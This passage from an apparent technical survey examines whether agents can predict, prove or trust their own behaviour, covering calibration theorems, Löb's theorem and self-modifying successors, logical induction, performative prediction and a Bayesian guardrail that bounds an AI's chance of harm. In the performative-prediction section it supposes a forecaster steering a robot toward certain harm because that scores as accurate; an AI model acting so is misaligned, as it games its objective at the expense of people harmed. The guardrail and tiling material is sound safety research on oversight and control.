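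An agent whose prior included alternation would predict the same sequence almost perfectly. But before the first trial both agents are equally certain that they will be calibrated, so an observer can't use that certainty to tell which agent to trust.

### No forecasting rule works on every sequence

Dawid wondered whether some prior might be calibrated whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that none can be. For any forecasting rule, the real chance of rain each day could be a function of the forecast that never equals the forecast. Among days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain would then approach a number other than the forecast.

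In a simpler version, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A deterministic rule fixes its forecasts in advance for every possible past, so anyone who knows the rule can write out the whole bad sequence beforehand, and the weather doesn't have to react to any announcement. For the coin agent, whose opening forecast is exactly 50%, the bad sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

Mark Schervish went further and showed that uncountably many sequences defeat every computable forecasting rule at once. According to Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Dawid replied that these sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster assigns the whole set of them probability zero. That is true, but it again uses the forecasters' own probabilities to measure how rare their failures are.

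Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, avoid the problem by letting the forecaster randomise. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a 49% forecast and not often enough on days with a 51% forecast. If the forecaster picks between 49% and 51% at random with suitable odds, the expected effects on the two errors almost cancel, whether or not it rains. Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster can become calibrated in this way on any sequence, with a probability as close to one as desired. The guarantee is behaviour-level because it concerns real frequencies and needs no prior.

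Its transfer condition is that the outcome does not depend on the random draw. Belot notes that randomising does not help by itself if the weather can respond to the forecast announced after the draw. An agent that forecasts its own actions could easily violate this condition, because its forecast may influence what it does.

The randomised forecasts can also be uninformative. On the alternating sequence, a forecaster could stay close to 50% forever and be calibrated. *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, 2003) extends the guarantee to any countable list of test sets, which could include the even-numbered days. Deterministic procedures can achieve a weaker property, which *Calibeating* calls continuous calibration. This property treats almost equal forecasts almost alike, so the coin agent satisfies it on the alternating sequence even though it misses the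 pattern.

### Is the certainty itself irrational?

Gordon Belot argues that this certainty counts against Bayesian theory as an account of rationality. His argument uses a topological notion of rarity, which can be explained with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence of zeros and ones by taking turns adding finite blocks of digits. A set of sequences is rare, or "meagre" in topology, if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it.

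For any forecasting rule, the sequences on which it is calibrated are rare, in the sense that if two players take turns extending a sequence of zeros and ones, the second can always prevent calibration. On each turn, the second player adds a one whenever the forecast is below 50% and a zero otherwise, and continues until the average error on high or low forecasts is at least a quarter. This happens infinitely often whatever the first player does, so the errors never converge to zero.

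Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, makes a similar argument about questions that no finite stretch of digits can settle, such as whether the whole sequence is periodic. A classic convergence theorem implies that a Bayesian agent is nevertheless certain that its probability for the right answer will approach one. Belot considers agents with open-minded priors, meaning that after any data, some further digits would raise their probability of periodicity to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. The second player can therefore make such an agent change its mind on every turn. The agent assigns probability one to the set of sequences on which it finds the truth, even though such sequences are rare.

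Belot accepts that non-Bayesian methods fail just as often on such questions. He objects that Bayesian theory requires an agent to assign probability zero to its own failure, even when the agent can see how hard the question is.

Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision*, accepts the argument against agents with precise probabilities. But the argument doesn't apply as straightforwardly to agents with imprecise probabilities, which Bayesians usually represent by a set of priors instead of a single prior. Weatherson therefore takes it as a reason to prefer imprecision. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, keeps precise probabilities and gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. The convergence theorem relies on this rule, and without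 it an agent can coherently doubt that it will find the truth.

*Deceptive credences* (2021) shows that the modest probabilities Elga proposes as a solution can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. The same objection applies to *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2019), which develops Elga's reply.

Other critics reject Belot's use of topology. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue that Belot's conditions would themselves require extreme opinions, for instance about long-run frequencies. In the game, the second player can add zeros until ones make up less than 10% of the sequence, then add ones on the next turn until they exceed 90%, and keep alternating forever. Sequences in which the frequency of ones settles are therefore topologically rare, and an agent that matched its probabilities to topological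 size would have to doubt that frequencies ever settle. Nielsen and Stewart answer that Belot never asks for this; his objection requires only that rationality permit some doubt.

Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, also separates probability from topology, but puts more emphasis on the fact that nobody observes an infinite sequence. If a prior gives every finite record positive probability, any finite record is compatible both with sequences on which the agent succeeds and with sequences on which it fails. Huttegger therefore recommends a mathematical framework that ignores differences of probability zero, and so treats the set of failures as empty. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, 2022) takes the opposite approach and adds infinitely small and infinitely large numbers to probability theory. For some questions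 that no finite data can approximate, the agent then gives its own failure a probability that is more than infinitely small.

Weatherson and Elga think that standard Bayesian theory needs changing, while Huttegger, like Cisewski and colleagues, wants to keep its basic assumptions. The critics of the topological approach seem right that Belot's results don't show that failure is likely. Real coin tosses produce sequences in which the frequency of heads settles down, and such sequences are topologically rare, so topological rarity is a poor guide to what will happen. But none of the replies shows that the agent's certainty is evidence that its forecasts are right. Huttegger agrees with earlier critics that the convergence theorem establishes only that the agent expects to reach the truth.

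### When forecasts merge with the truth

A different theorem gives conditions under which the forecasts really do become accurate. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962), in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, compare two probability distributions updated on the same data. Let P describe the real probabilities and Π the agent's prior. The condition is that

if P(A) > 0, then Π(A) > 0, for every event A.

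If the prior gives positive probability to everything that can really happen, then with real probability one, the largest difference across all future events between the agent's updated probability and the real one shrinks to zero.

This condition also turns Dawid's theorem into a guarantee about the agent's actual behaviour. By the theorem, lasting miscalibration has prior probability zero. Under the condition, any event with prior probability zero also has real probability zero, so the agent will be calibrated with real probability one.

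The simplest way to meet the condition is to give the true distribution itself a positive weight w in the prior. The prior probability of any record is then at least w times its real probability, so however long the record becomes, the truth can outpredict the agent by a factor of at most 1/w. Each bad forecast uses up part of that allowance. For yes-or-no outcomes, a standard calculation gives

expected sum of (real probability − forecast)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

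With w = 1%, the right side is about 2.3. A forecast that is wrong by 50 percentage points adds 0.25 to the sum, so the expected number of errors of that size is at most about nine, however long the agent runs. If the coin agent had given strict alternation a prior probability of 1%, ten trials would have raised that probability to 97%.

The condition is stricter than it looks because "everything that can really happen" includes events in the infinite future. Suppose the original coin agent watches a fair coin. The frequency of ones will converge to exactly one half, but the agent spread its prior evenly over all biases and so gave that exact value probability zero. The condition fails, and the agent will never believe that the long-run frequency is exactly one half. Its forecasts of the next toss still converge to 50%. Dawid describes this more lenient case, in which a prior spread over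 a whole model gives real calibration if the model contains the truth and the data can identify it.

A widely spread prior doesn't always lead an agent to the true probabilities, though. Belot reports David Freedman's theorem that, when a process has finitely many possible outcomes with fixed probabilities, an agent learns those probabilities if its prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of them. Freedman also found that, when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, some priors that meet this requirement still lead an agent to become more and more confident of the wrong probabilities.

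An agent can't confirm the condition by examining its own prior, because the condition also concerns the real distribution P. The coin agent would report that it had considered every possible bias. A proposed bound on an AI's real chance of causing harm relies on the same kind of condition, which examining a prior can't confirm either.

### Forecasting one's own actions

When an agent forecasts its own behaviour, the real distribution is the one its decision procedure produces. Suppose a robot alternates between two aisles but models itself as choosing at random with a fixed bias. Like the coin agent, it will be certain that its self-predictions are calibrated, even though it misses the alternation.

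Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) applies merging to agents that learn about one another in a repeated game. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to everything that can happen under the strategies the players actually use, the players eventually predict the course of the game accurately. Game theorists say such beliefs contain a "grain of truth" when they give positive probability to the true strategies themselves.

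Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, design an agent that learns about itself in a similar way. Their starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and plans by searching through its possible future actions. Their agent, Self-AIXI, replaces most of this search with a forecast of what it will do. For each action a after a history h, the forecast is

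ζ(a | h) = Σ w(π | h) × π(a | h),

where the sum runs over candidate policies π, and w(π | h) is the posterior weight of each. A policy specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. Self-AIXI estimates how well each available action would turn out if it afterwards behaved as ζ predicts, and takes the best one. Catt and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, its behaviour converges to AIXI's.

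By the merging argument, Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions if the candidates include its own policy with positive weight. This condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on ζ, which depends on the candidates. Including every computable policy doesn't solve the problem, since an agent that weighs them all exactly is not itself computable. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class of policies that contains the ideal agents reasoning about that class. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves query it, and that randomises when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) develops this solution and applies it to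 self-predicting agents.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of the world it predicts. The agent has a single prior over both its observations and its actions, so it can learn about other agents that run similar algorithms from its own choices. The paper shows that such agents can form consistent predictions of one another and cooperate in ways that conventional agents can't. The results assume ideal agents with unlimited computation. Logical induction, a computable way of assigning probabilities to unproved statements, addresses some of the same problems for agents that must compute their beliefs.

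Even a grain of truth ensures accurate forecasts only along the history that actually occurs. Suppose that each day an agent like Self-AIXI can stay outside a room for a reward of 1, or enter and find a button. Pressing the button gives a reward of 10, and entering without pressing it gives 0. If the agent predicts only a 5% chance that it would press, it values entering at 0.5, so it stays outside every day. Once inside, it would compare 10 with 0 and press. Its forecast that it will stay outside is right every day, but its forecast of what it would do in the room is badly wrong and is never corrected, because it never enters. A proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI has to exclude such cases by assumption, because AIXI would enter the room. The same problem affects an agent's forecast of how it would behave in an emergency if it has never been in one.

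## What can an agent prove or consistently predict about its own actions?

An agent that can read its own program can prove many facts about what it will do. But it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so it can't show by proof alone that its future proofs will be reliable. Some statements about its actions are true only because the agent proved them and acted on the proof. Reading a forecast can also lead the agent to act differently, which makes the forecast wrong.

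### Provable and true

A statement is provable in a system of logic if it follows from the system's axioms by the system's rules. A provable statement can be false if one of the axioms is false. For example, the warehouse robot could prove that the way through a glass wall is open if it had the false axiom that its laser detects every wall.

Soundness means the same for a proof system as for a verifier. If Prov(φ) stands for "the system proves φ", the system is sound if, for every statement φ,

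Prov(φ) → φ: if the system proves φ, then φ is true.

This transfer condition has the same form as the one for beliefs, with proof in place of belief. Engineers who trust the axioms can assume it. An agent that reasons inside the system and wants to rely on proofs it hasn't seen yet would have to prove it within that system.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that rules this out. It applies to any system T that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check:

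If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove that its proofs of φ are reliable only if it can prove φ anyway.

The argument uses a self-referential statement ψ. By a standard construction, T proves that ψ is equivalent to Prov(ψ) → φ, or "if T proves this statement, then φ". Suppose that T proves Prov(φ) → φ.

1. T can show that a proof of ψ would lead to a proof of φ. Anyone with a proof of ψ also has a proof of the equivalent statement Prov(ψ) → φ. Checking the proof of ψ yields a proof of Prov(ψ), and the two together yield φ. So T proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ).
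2. Combining this with the supposition, T proves Prov(ψ) → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
4. T can check its own proof of ψ, so it proves Prov(ψ).
5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, follows from Löb's theorem when φ is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

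### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft. They considered agents that take an action only after proving that it achieves the agents' goal. They wanted such agents to "tile", meaning that each could approve a successor of the same design.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show where this fails. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof checks and the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes T is sound can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback.

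Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself into a successor with the same design and an equally good fallback. It can prove from the successor's code that the successor will either take its fallback or take an action that T proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the action is at least as good, the agent needs Prov(φ) → φ for statements of this kind, which T can't prove. So the agent can't approve this harmless rewrite using the argument that convinced its designers to build the agent. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

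Adding the missing principle as an axiom makes the problem worse. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system proves that every available action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, so an agent using that system could justify taking any of them.

The agent can't avoid the obstacle by predicting a smarter successor's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. In a later paper, Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, and they call reasoning about smarter successors Vingean reflection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published much of this work, introduces the paper in *New report* (2015). Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents would base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but they consider proofs the best available model of reasoning abstractly about a successor.

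### The button that nobody presses

Too much trust in one's successors can be as harmful as too little. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. It can press the button now or wait. If it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same program. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or find an argument that the button will still get pressed, and concludes that waiting is fine. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

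At every moment, this agent believes it will eventually press the button, but it never does. In the notation used for verified robots, □ **B** ◇ pressed is true and ◇ pressed is false. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids this procrastination paradox because it can't prove that its later self's reasoning is reliable. It therefore can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that any solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back. An earlier proposal by Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities instead of proofs, failed in almost the same way.

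### Partial remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a descending chain of systems. T₀ is ZFC, and each later system adds the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify an eighth this way.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each can trust the next, so the rewrites never have to stop. However, each system trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every time t, a certain checkable property holds", such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". "Someone eventually presses the button" doesn't have this form, because no finite wait can refute it. Fallenstein and Soares also adapt the method to an agent that maximises a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less.

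Another option is to assume more mathematics. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) added a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" to a working theorem prover. Their construction assumes a large cardinal, a kind of infinite set so large that the usual axioms can't prove it exists. The agent then needs some other reason to believe that the cardinal exists.

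These methods also leave gaps in what an agent can trust. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, describes an agent that trusts its copies about later decisions but not about the one it faces now, so it can't take a copy's advice on that decision. Most of the designs also fail when an agent runs out of memory and writes its conclusions in a notebook, because when it reads them later, it has no proof that they are true.

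*Escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that the problem rests on a confusion. An agent that acts on proofs in a system already believes, outside the system, that the system is sound. If it extends this belief to proofs that other agents find in the same system, the obstacle disappears. This describes well how people use mathematics. But to choose between successors, an agent has to combine the belief with other premises, and it then reasons in a stronger system than the one it started with. If a successor is to reason in the same way, the agent must also trust the stronger system, and the same obstacle arises for that system.

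A more practical approach is to rely on a proof checker outside the agent. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), a language model, a person or a search program can propose changes to a running system, each with a proof. A small trusted program checks the proof before admitting the change. In the main example, every change must preserve the results of existing programs. The checker accepts a change that lets a number at the start of a list multiply the rest, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, since existing programs such as (+ 1 2) still give the same results, in this case 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. People still have to assume that the checker is sound, and the proof covers only what the change preserves, not whether the new behaviour is wise.

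### Trust based on expected utility

Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and some researchers have moved toward that kind of reasoning. One participant in the discussion of *Seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski's call for work on tiling, abandons the Löbian approach because probabilistic results look strong enough and require solutions that look less suspicious.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for agents that follow updateless decision theory. These agents take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they would face. If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once and the world rewards only outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because any such policy has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same without the modification. Demski and colleagues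 find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has planned everything in advance has no later decisions left to trust.

Demski and colleagues' main theorem covers an agent that decides as it goes. The agent doesn't know which action it will take later, only that it will apply its decision rule. To prove that the agent won't want to modify itself, they have to assume, among other things, that it already estimates the value of that later action at least as highly as it would if it knew which action was best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also limit each self-modification to changing the response to a single observation.

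The probabilities in these theorems are the agent's own beliefs, so the theorems guarantee only that the agent expects no benefit from changing itself. A robot that mistakes glass for open floor could satisfy this guarantee and pass the mistake on to every later version.

### The five-and-ten problem

Even a sound proof system can lead an agent to a bad choice. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and its utility is the amount it takes. It takes the ten by default, but it first searches for a proof that taking the five would give it more. Let φ be the statement

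"If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0."

Assume that the agent knows its own program and can search through every proof.

1. Suppose that the agent's system proves φ. The agent finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false.
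4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the agent's program and the payoffs, so the system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves Prov(φ) → φ.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves φ.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent has proved only true statements and followed its own rule correctly, but it is five dollars worse off. Soundness is not enough as a transfer condition here, because it guarantees only that "if I take the ten, I get 0" is true as a statement of logic. The agent needed to know what would have happened if it had taken the ten, which a conditional with a false "if" part does not show.

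Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* credits Vladimir Slepnev with constructing an agent that makes this mistake while reasoning in a sound formal system. Slepnev's agent tries to prove what each action would yield and takes the best one. Fallenstein shows that the mistake also affects agents with a default action and a time limit on their search. This matters for more realistic designs, because few agents could prove that an action is the best possible, but many might look for one they can prove is better than a default.

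Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents avoid this problem because they never compare actions. For example, an agent might take an action only if it has proved that the action yields at least 7. If the agent took the five because it had proved "if I take the five, I get at least 7", that statement would be false. A sound system proves only true statements, so the agent can't take the five. However, someone has to set the target. With a target of 5, the agent could take either note, and with a target of 11 it could justify neither.

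Slepnev's repair for agents that do compare actions is to "play chicken" with the proof system. If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action. A sound system then can't prove that the agent won't take the ten, because the agent would respond to the proof by taking it. This also rules out the misleading proof that taking the ten yields 0. The system can prove from the payoffs that taking the ten yields 10, so the two results together would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten.

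This argument assumes that the agent can find every relevant proof. The rule also makes any unsoundness in the agent's proof system dangerous. If a faulty axiom let a robot prove that it won't drive off the loading dock, the rule would make it drive off.

### Logical induction

An agent with limited time often has to act before it can prove or disprove a relevant statement. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved statements, including statements about what programs will do. The probabilities serve as prices in a market where efficient programs, called traders, buy and sell shares that pay 1 if a statement turns out to be true. The algorithm chooses its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept assigning 50% to every statement in a sequence that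 alternates between true and false, a trader could profit from the pattern forever, so the algorithm must eventually learn the pattern.

The self-trust theorem shows that the algorithm expects its beliefs to change only for good reasons. Roughly, the probability it now assigns to a statement, conditional on later considering that statement more than 95% likely, is at least 95%, even if it currently thinks the statement unlikely.

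This form of trust avoids paradox because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, the theorem gives the algorithm only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. The paradox would arise from a statement such as "my later self will give this statement a probability below 50%". If the later probability is exactly 50%, the statement is false, so the algorithm gives it a very low probability when it supposes this. When it supposes only that the later probability is extremely close to 50%, it gives the statement a probability of roughly 50%.

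The calibration theorem relates the algorithm's probabilities to the truth. It applies to any efficiently generated list of statements that can all be proved or disproved from the underlying axioms. If the algorithm gives infinitely many of these statements a probability of about 30%, the fraction of them that are true comes arbitrarily close to 30% again and again, though it may drift away in between unless the algorithm learns the answers quickly enough. Unlike Dawid's theorem, this result doesn't use the forecaster's own probabilities to measure how rare its failures are. But it counts a statement as true when it is provable from the axioms, so for claims about the world it still depends on the axioms being sound.

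Neither theorem bounds the algorithm's error after a given amount of computation. An algorithm that gave nonsensical answers for its first billion steps and then worked properly would still satisfy both, because changing finitely many answers makes no difference in the limit. Demski and colleagues note that the early beliefs of such an algorithm "can be almost anything". Someone deciding today whether to trust its forecast of a robot's next move would need such a bound.

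The five-and-ten problem also returns. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader who bets that taking an action would turn out badly. The agent avoids the action because of the resulting low price, so the bet is never tested. The trader loses no money and can make the same bet the next day.

One attempted fix makes the agent try every action with a small probability, so that the trader loses money on a false bet. The agent then has to take some actions it believes are bad, which may be unacceptable if one of them could kill someone. Random trials also won't show what a deliberate choice would have led to if a rival responds differently to random moves than to deliberate ones.

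### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a robot reads a forecast of whether it will turn left or right at the next junction, and then does the opposite. Any forecast of "left" or "right" that it reads will be wrong. A forecaster who kept the prediction secret could be right every time, but a robot can't use its own forecasts without knowing them.

A probability leaves more room. Let g(q) be the real probability that the robot turns left after reading that it will do so with probability q. A correct forecast is a fixed point of g, a value for which

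g(q) = q.

If the real probability g(q) varies continuously with the forecast q, g has at least one fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the real probability. At q = 0 the real probability can't be below the forecast, and at q = 1 it can't be above it, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1. If g(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q, for example, the correct forecast is 60%. But if the robot turns left exactly when the forecast is below 50%, g jumps from 1 to 0 and has no fixed point. Rain that responds to forecasts in the same way defeats any deterministic forecasting rule.

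Even when a fixed point exists, a forecaster may not find it. The forecaster could announce a forecast, observe how often the robot turns left, announce that frequency, and repeat. For g(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q and a first forecast of 0%, the next forecasts are 90%, 45%, 67.5%, 56.25% and so on, and the error halves each time. For g(q) = 1 − q, a forecaster who starts at 20% goes to 80%, then back to 20%, and never reaches the correct forecast of 50%.

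Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the same process in machine learning, where a deployed model changes the data that its developers later use to retrain it. Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes once people or machines respond to the model. The settings θ* are performatively stable if

θ* minimises the expected loss on outcomes drawn from D(θ*).

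A stable model is already the best fit to the outcomes that follow from acting on its predictions, rather than just to past outcomes, so it needs no retraining.

Retraining converges to a stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the outcomes shift when the settings change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of the loss changes. If the robot's forecaster uses half the squared error as its loss, γ and β are both 1, so the condition requires the robot's behaviour to change by less than the forecast does. Retraining converges when g(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q, which gives an ε of 0.5, but not when g(q) = 1 − q, which gives an ε of 1.

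Forecasts can also fulfil themselves. If g(q) = 3q² − 2q³, the robot tends to act as forecast, and forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are all correct. Repeated retraining moves forecasts above 50% towards 100% and forecasts below 50% towards 0%. If the forecast were about causing harm instead of turning left, a robot certain to cause harm would be as predictable as one certain not to. Grading the forecaster on accuracy therefore gives it no incentive to prefer the harmless robot. If it can steer the robot to either extreme, it does have an incentive to do so, because intermediate forecasts leave the robot's action uncertain.

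Some predictions are meant to prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a medical prediction made to prevent an illness. A robot that predicts a collision and brakes in time has also made a useful forecast that didn't come true. To judge the forecast, an engineer would have to know what the robot would have done without it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the goal of performative prediction as finding models that work well on the data they bring about. Similarly, if training a system to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, its predictions have to fit the changed behaviour.

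When two agents predict each other, each one's behaviour changes while the other is still learning it. In a game where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match, a player who follows a predictable pattern loses to an opponent who learns it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* shows that, under its assumptions, Bayesian agents that repeatedly play a known game approach an equilibrium, even when that equilibrium requires unpredictable choices. The authors find this surprising because nothing in Bayesian theory requires such agents to randomise.

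### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still deciding can assign probabilities to their own options. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines two of their arguments.

One argument relies on the idea that a probability is a rate at which someone is willing to bet. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine, and someone offers you a bet that pays $100 if you choose red. You would probably accept the bet and choose red. Your willingness to bet reflects the prize and how much you like red wine, so it doesn't measure how likely you thought you were to choose red before the offer.

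The other argument is that such probabilities are useless. You choose by comparing how good the options are, and knowing that you have a 70% chance of choosing red doesn't make red any better.

Rabinowicz concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, maintains that the two can't coherently go together. James Joyce and Alan Hájek side with Rabinowicz. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that before dinner you may assign a probability to choosing red, and that starting to deliberate doesn't make it irrational to keep it. Vavova admires Hájek's case against the arguments that deliberation crowds out prediction, but thinks it leaves a real puzzle about how the two are related.

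The betting argument seems to show only that bets are a poor way to measure these probabilities, since betting on a choice changes it. The argument from uselessness is stronger for an agent making a single isolated choice than for one that works with others. For example, a robot still choosing between two aisles may need to tell a second robot how likely it is to take each one.

Levi and Spohn's position has a counterpart in the design of proof-based agents. The rule of playing chicken keeps the agent from proving what it will do before it decides. Without that rule, the agent could reject the ten-dollar note because of a conditional that was true only because it took the five. Demski and colleagues similarly have their agent evaluate "I take this action" before it knows the details of its own policy. These designs rule out advance certainty but still allow the agent to assign probabilities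 to its actions. Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a related limit that also applies to outside observers: if an agent is free to choose between its options, its action may not always be predictable, even if it never randomises and the predictor has full information about the agent and its situation. The robot that reads a forecast and does the opposite is an example, as long as the predictor has to show it the forecast.

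## Can an AI's own estimates of harm bound the real chance of harm?

An AI's own estimates can bound the real chance of harm if one of the theories it considers is true and it judges every action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind. The bound uses the real probabilities, unlike Dawid's theorem, which uses the forecaster's own, so it can support a guarantee about what actually happens. It requires the AI's prior to give the true theory some weight, which is also the simplest way to ensure that forecasts merge with the truth.

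The bound is meant for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and rejects it if the risk is too high. Nobody can test an AI in every possible situation, so the guardrail checks actions while the system runs. A theory here is a complete description of how observations arise, and it gives a probability of harm for every action.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts whose views all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose 99 of 100 members consider an action harmless and one gives it a 50% chance of causing harm. The average estimate is 0.5%, which is a hundred times too low if the dissenter is right. The committee's highest estimate, here 50%, can never be lower than the correct member's.

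If the guardrail blocked an action whenever any conceivable theory predicted harm, it would block everything. It therefore has to drop theories that the evidence has made implausible, while keeping the true one.

### Why the true theory stays plausible

Let w be the prior weight of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the designers accept. The central result is:

With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × w.

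The proof tracks the number 1/posterior, which grows as the true theory loses weight.

1. A new observation multiplies 1/posterior by a ratio. The top of the ratio is the probability that all the theories together, weighted by their posteriors, gave to the observation. The bottom is the probability that the true theory gave to it.
2. Observations really occur with the true theory's probabilities. In the expected value of the ratio, those probabilities cancel the bottom, which leaves a sum of probabilities that is at most 1. So 1/posterior is never expected to rise.
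3. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that is never expected to rise has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Here the starting value is 1/w, so the posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling to δ × w.

Bengio and colleagues compare 1/posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, an investor could make money on average by buying the stock and waiting for that to happen.

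The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior is at most 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior is α or more. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, and

real risk of an action ≤ highest risk that any theory in the set gives it.

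This holds for all actions and all times at once, so the optimizer's curse doesn't invalidate it, as with SafeOpt's error band. The data also don't have to come from a fixed distribution, which matters because a learning agent changes its behaviour and therefore what it observes.

Bengio and colleagues prove a tighter bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. In that setting, the posterior converges to the true theory, so the guardrail can eventually use only the theory with the highest product of posterior and risk. But the theorem doesn't establish when this becomes safe, and they consider its assumption about the data unrealistic.

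### A veto for very unlikely theories

In their experiment, there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start. The true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so for δ = 5%,

α < 0.05 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00005.

A theory with a posterior probability of one in 20,000 can therefore still block an action. If there were a million equally likely theories, α would have to be about a thousand times smaller.

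A simpler version of the bound avoids ranking the theories. It multiplies each theory's risk by its posterior, takes the highest result and divides by δ × w, which here means multiplying by 20,480. If a theory has a posterior of 1% and gives an action a 1% risk, the bound is above 200%, which is uninformative. The ranked set is much more useful but harder to compute.

The experiment uses a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of an imaginary slot machine. Each of the ten arms has some of ten possible features. The agent can see an arm's features but doesn't know which ones raise the reward. Each feature that raises the reward adds 1 to the arm's average, and individual rewards vary randomly around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The 1,024 theories are the possible sets of features that raise the reward.

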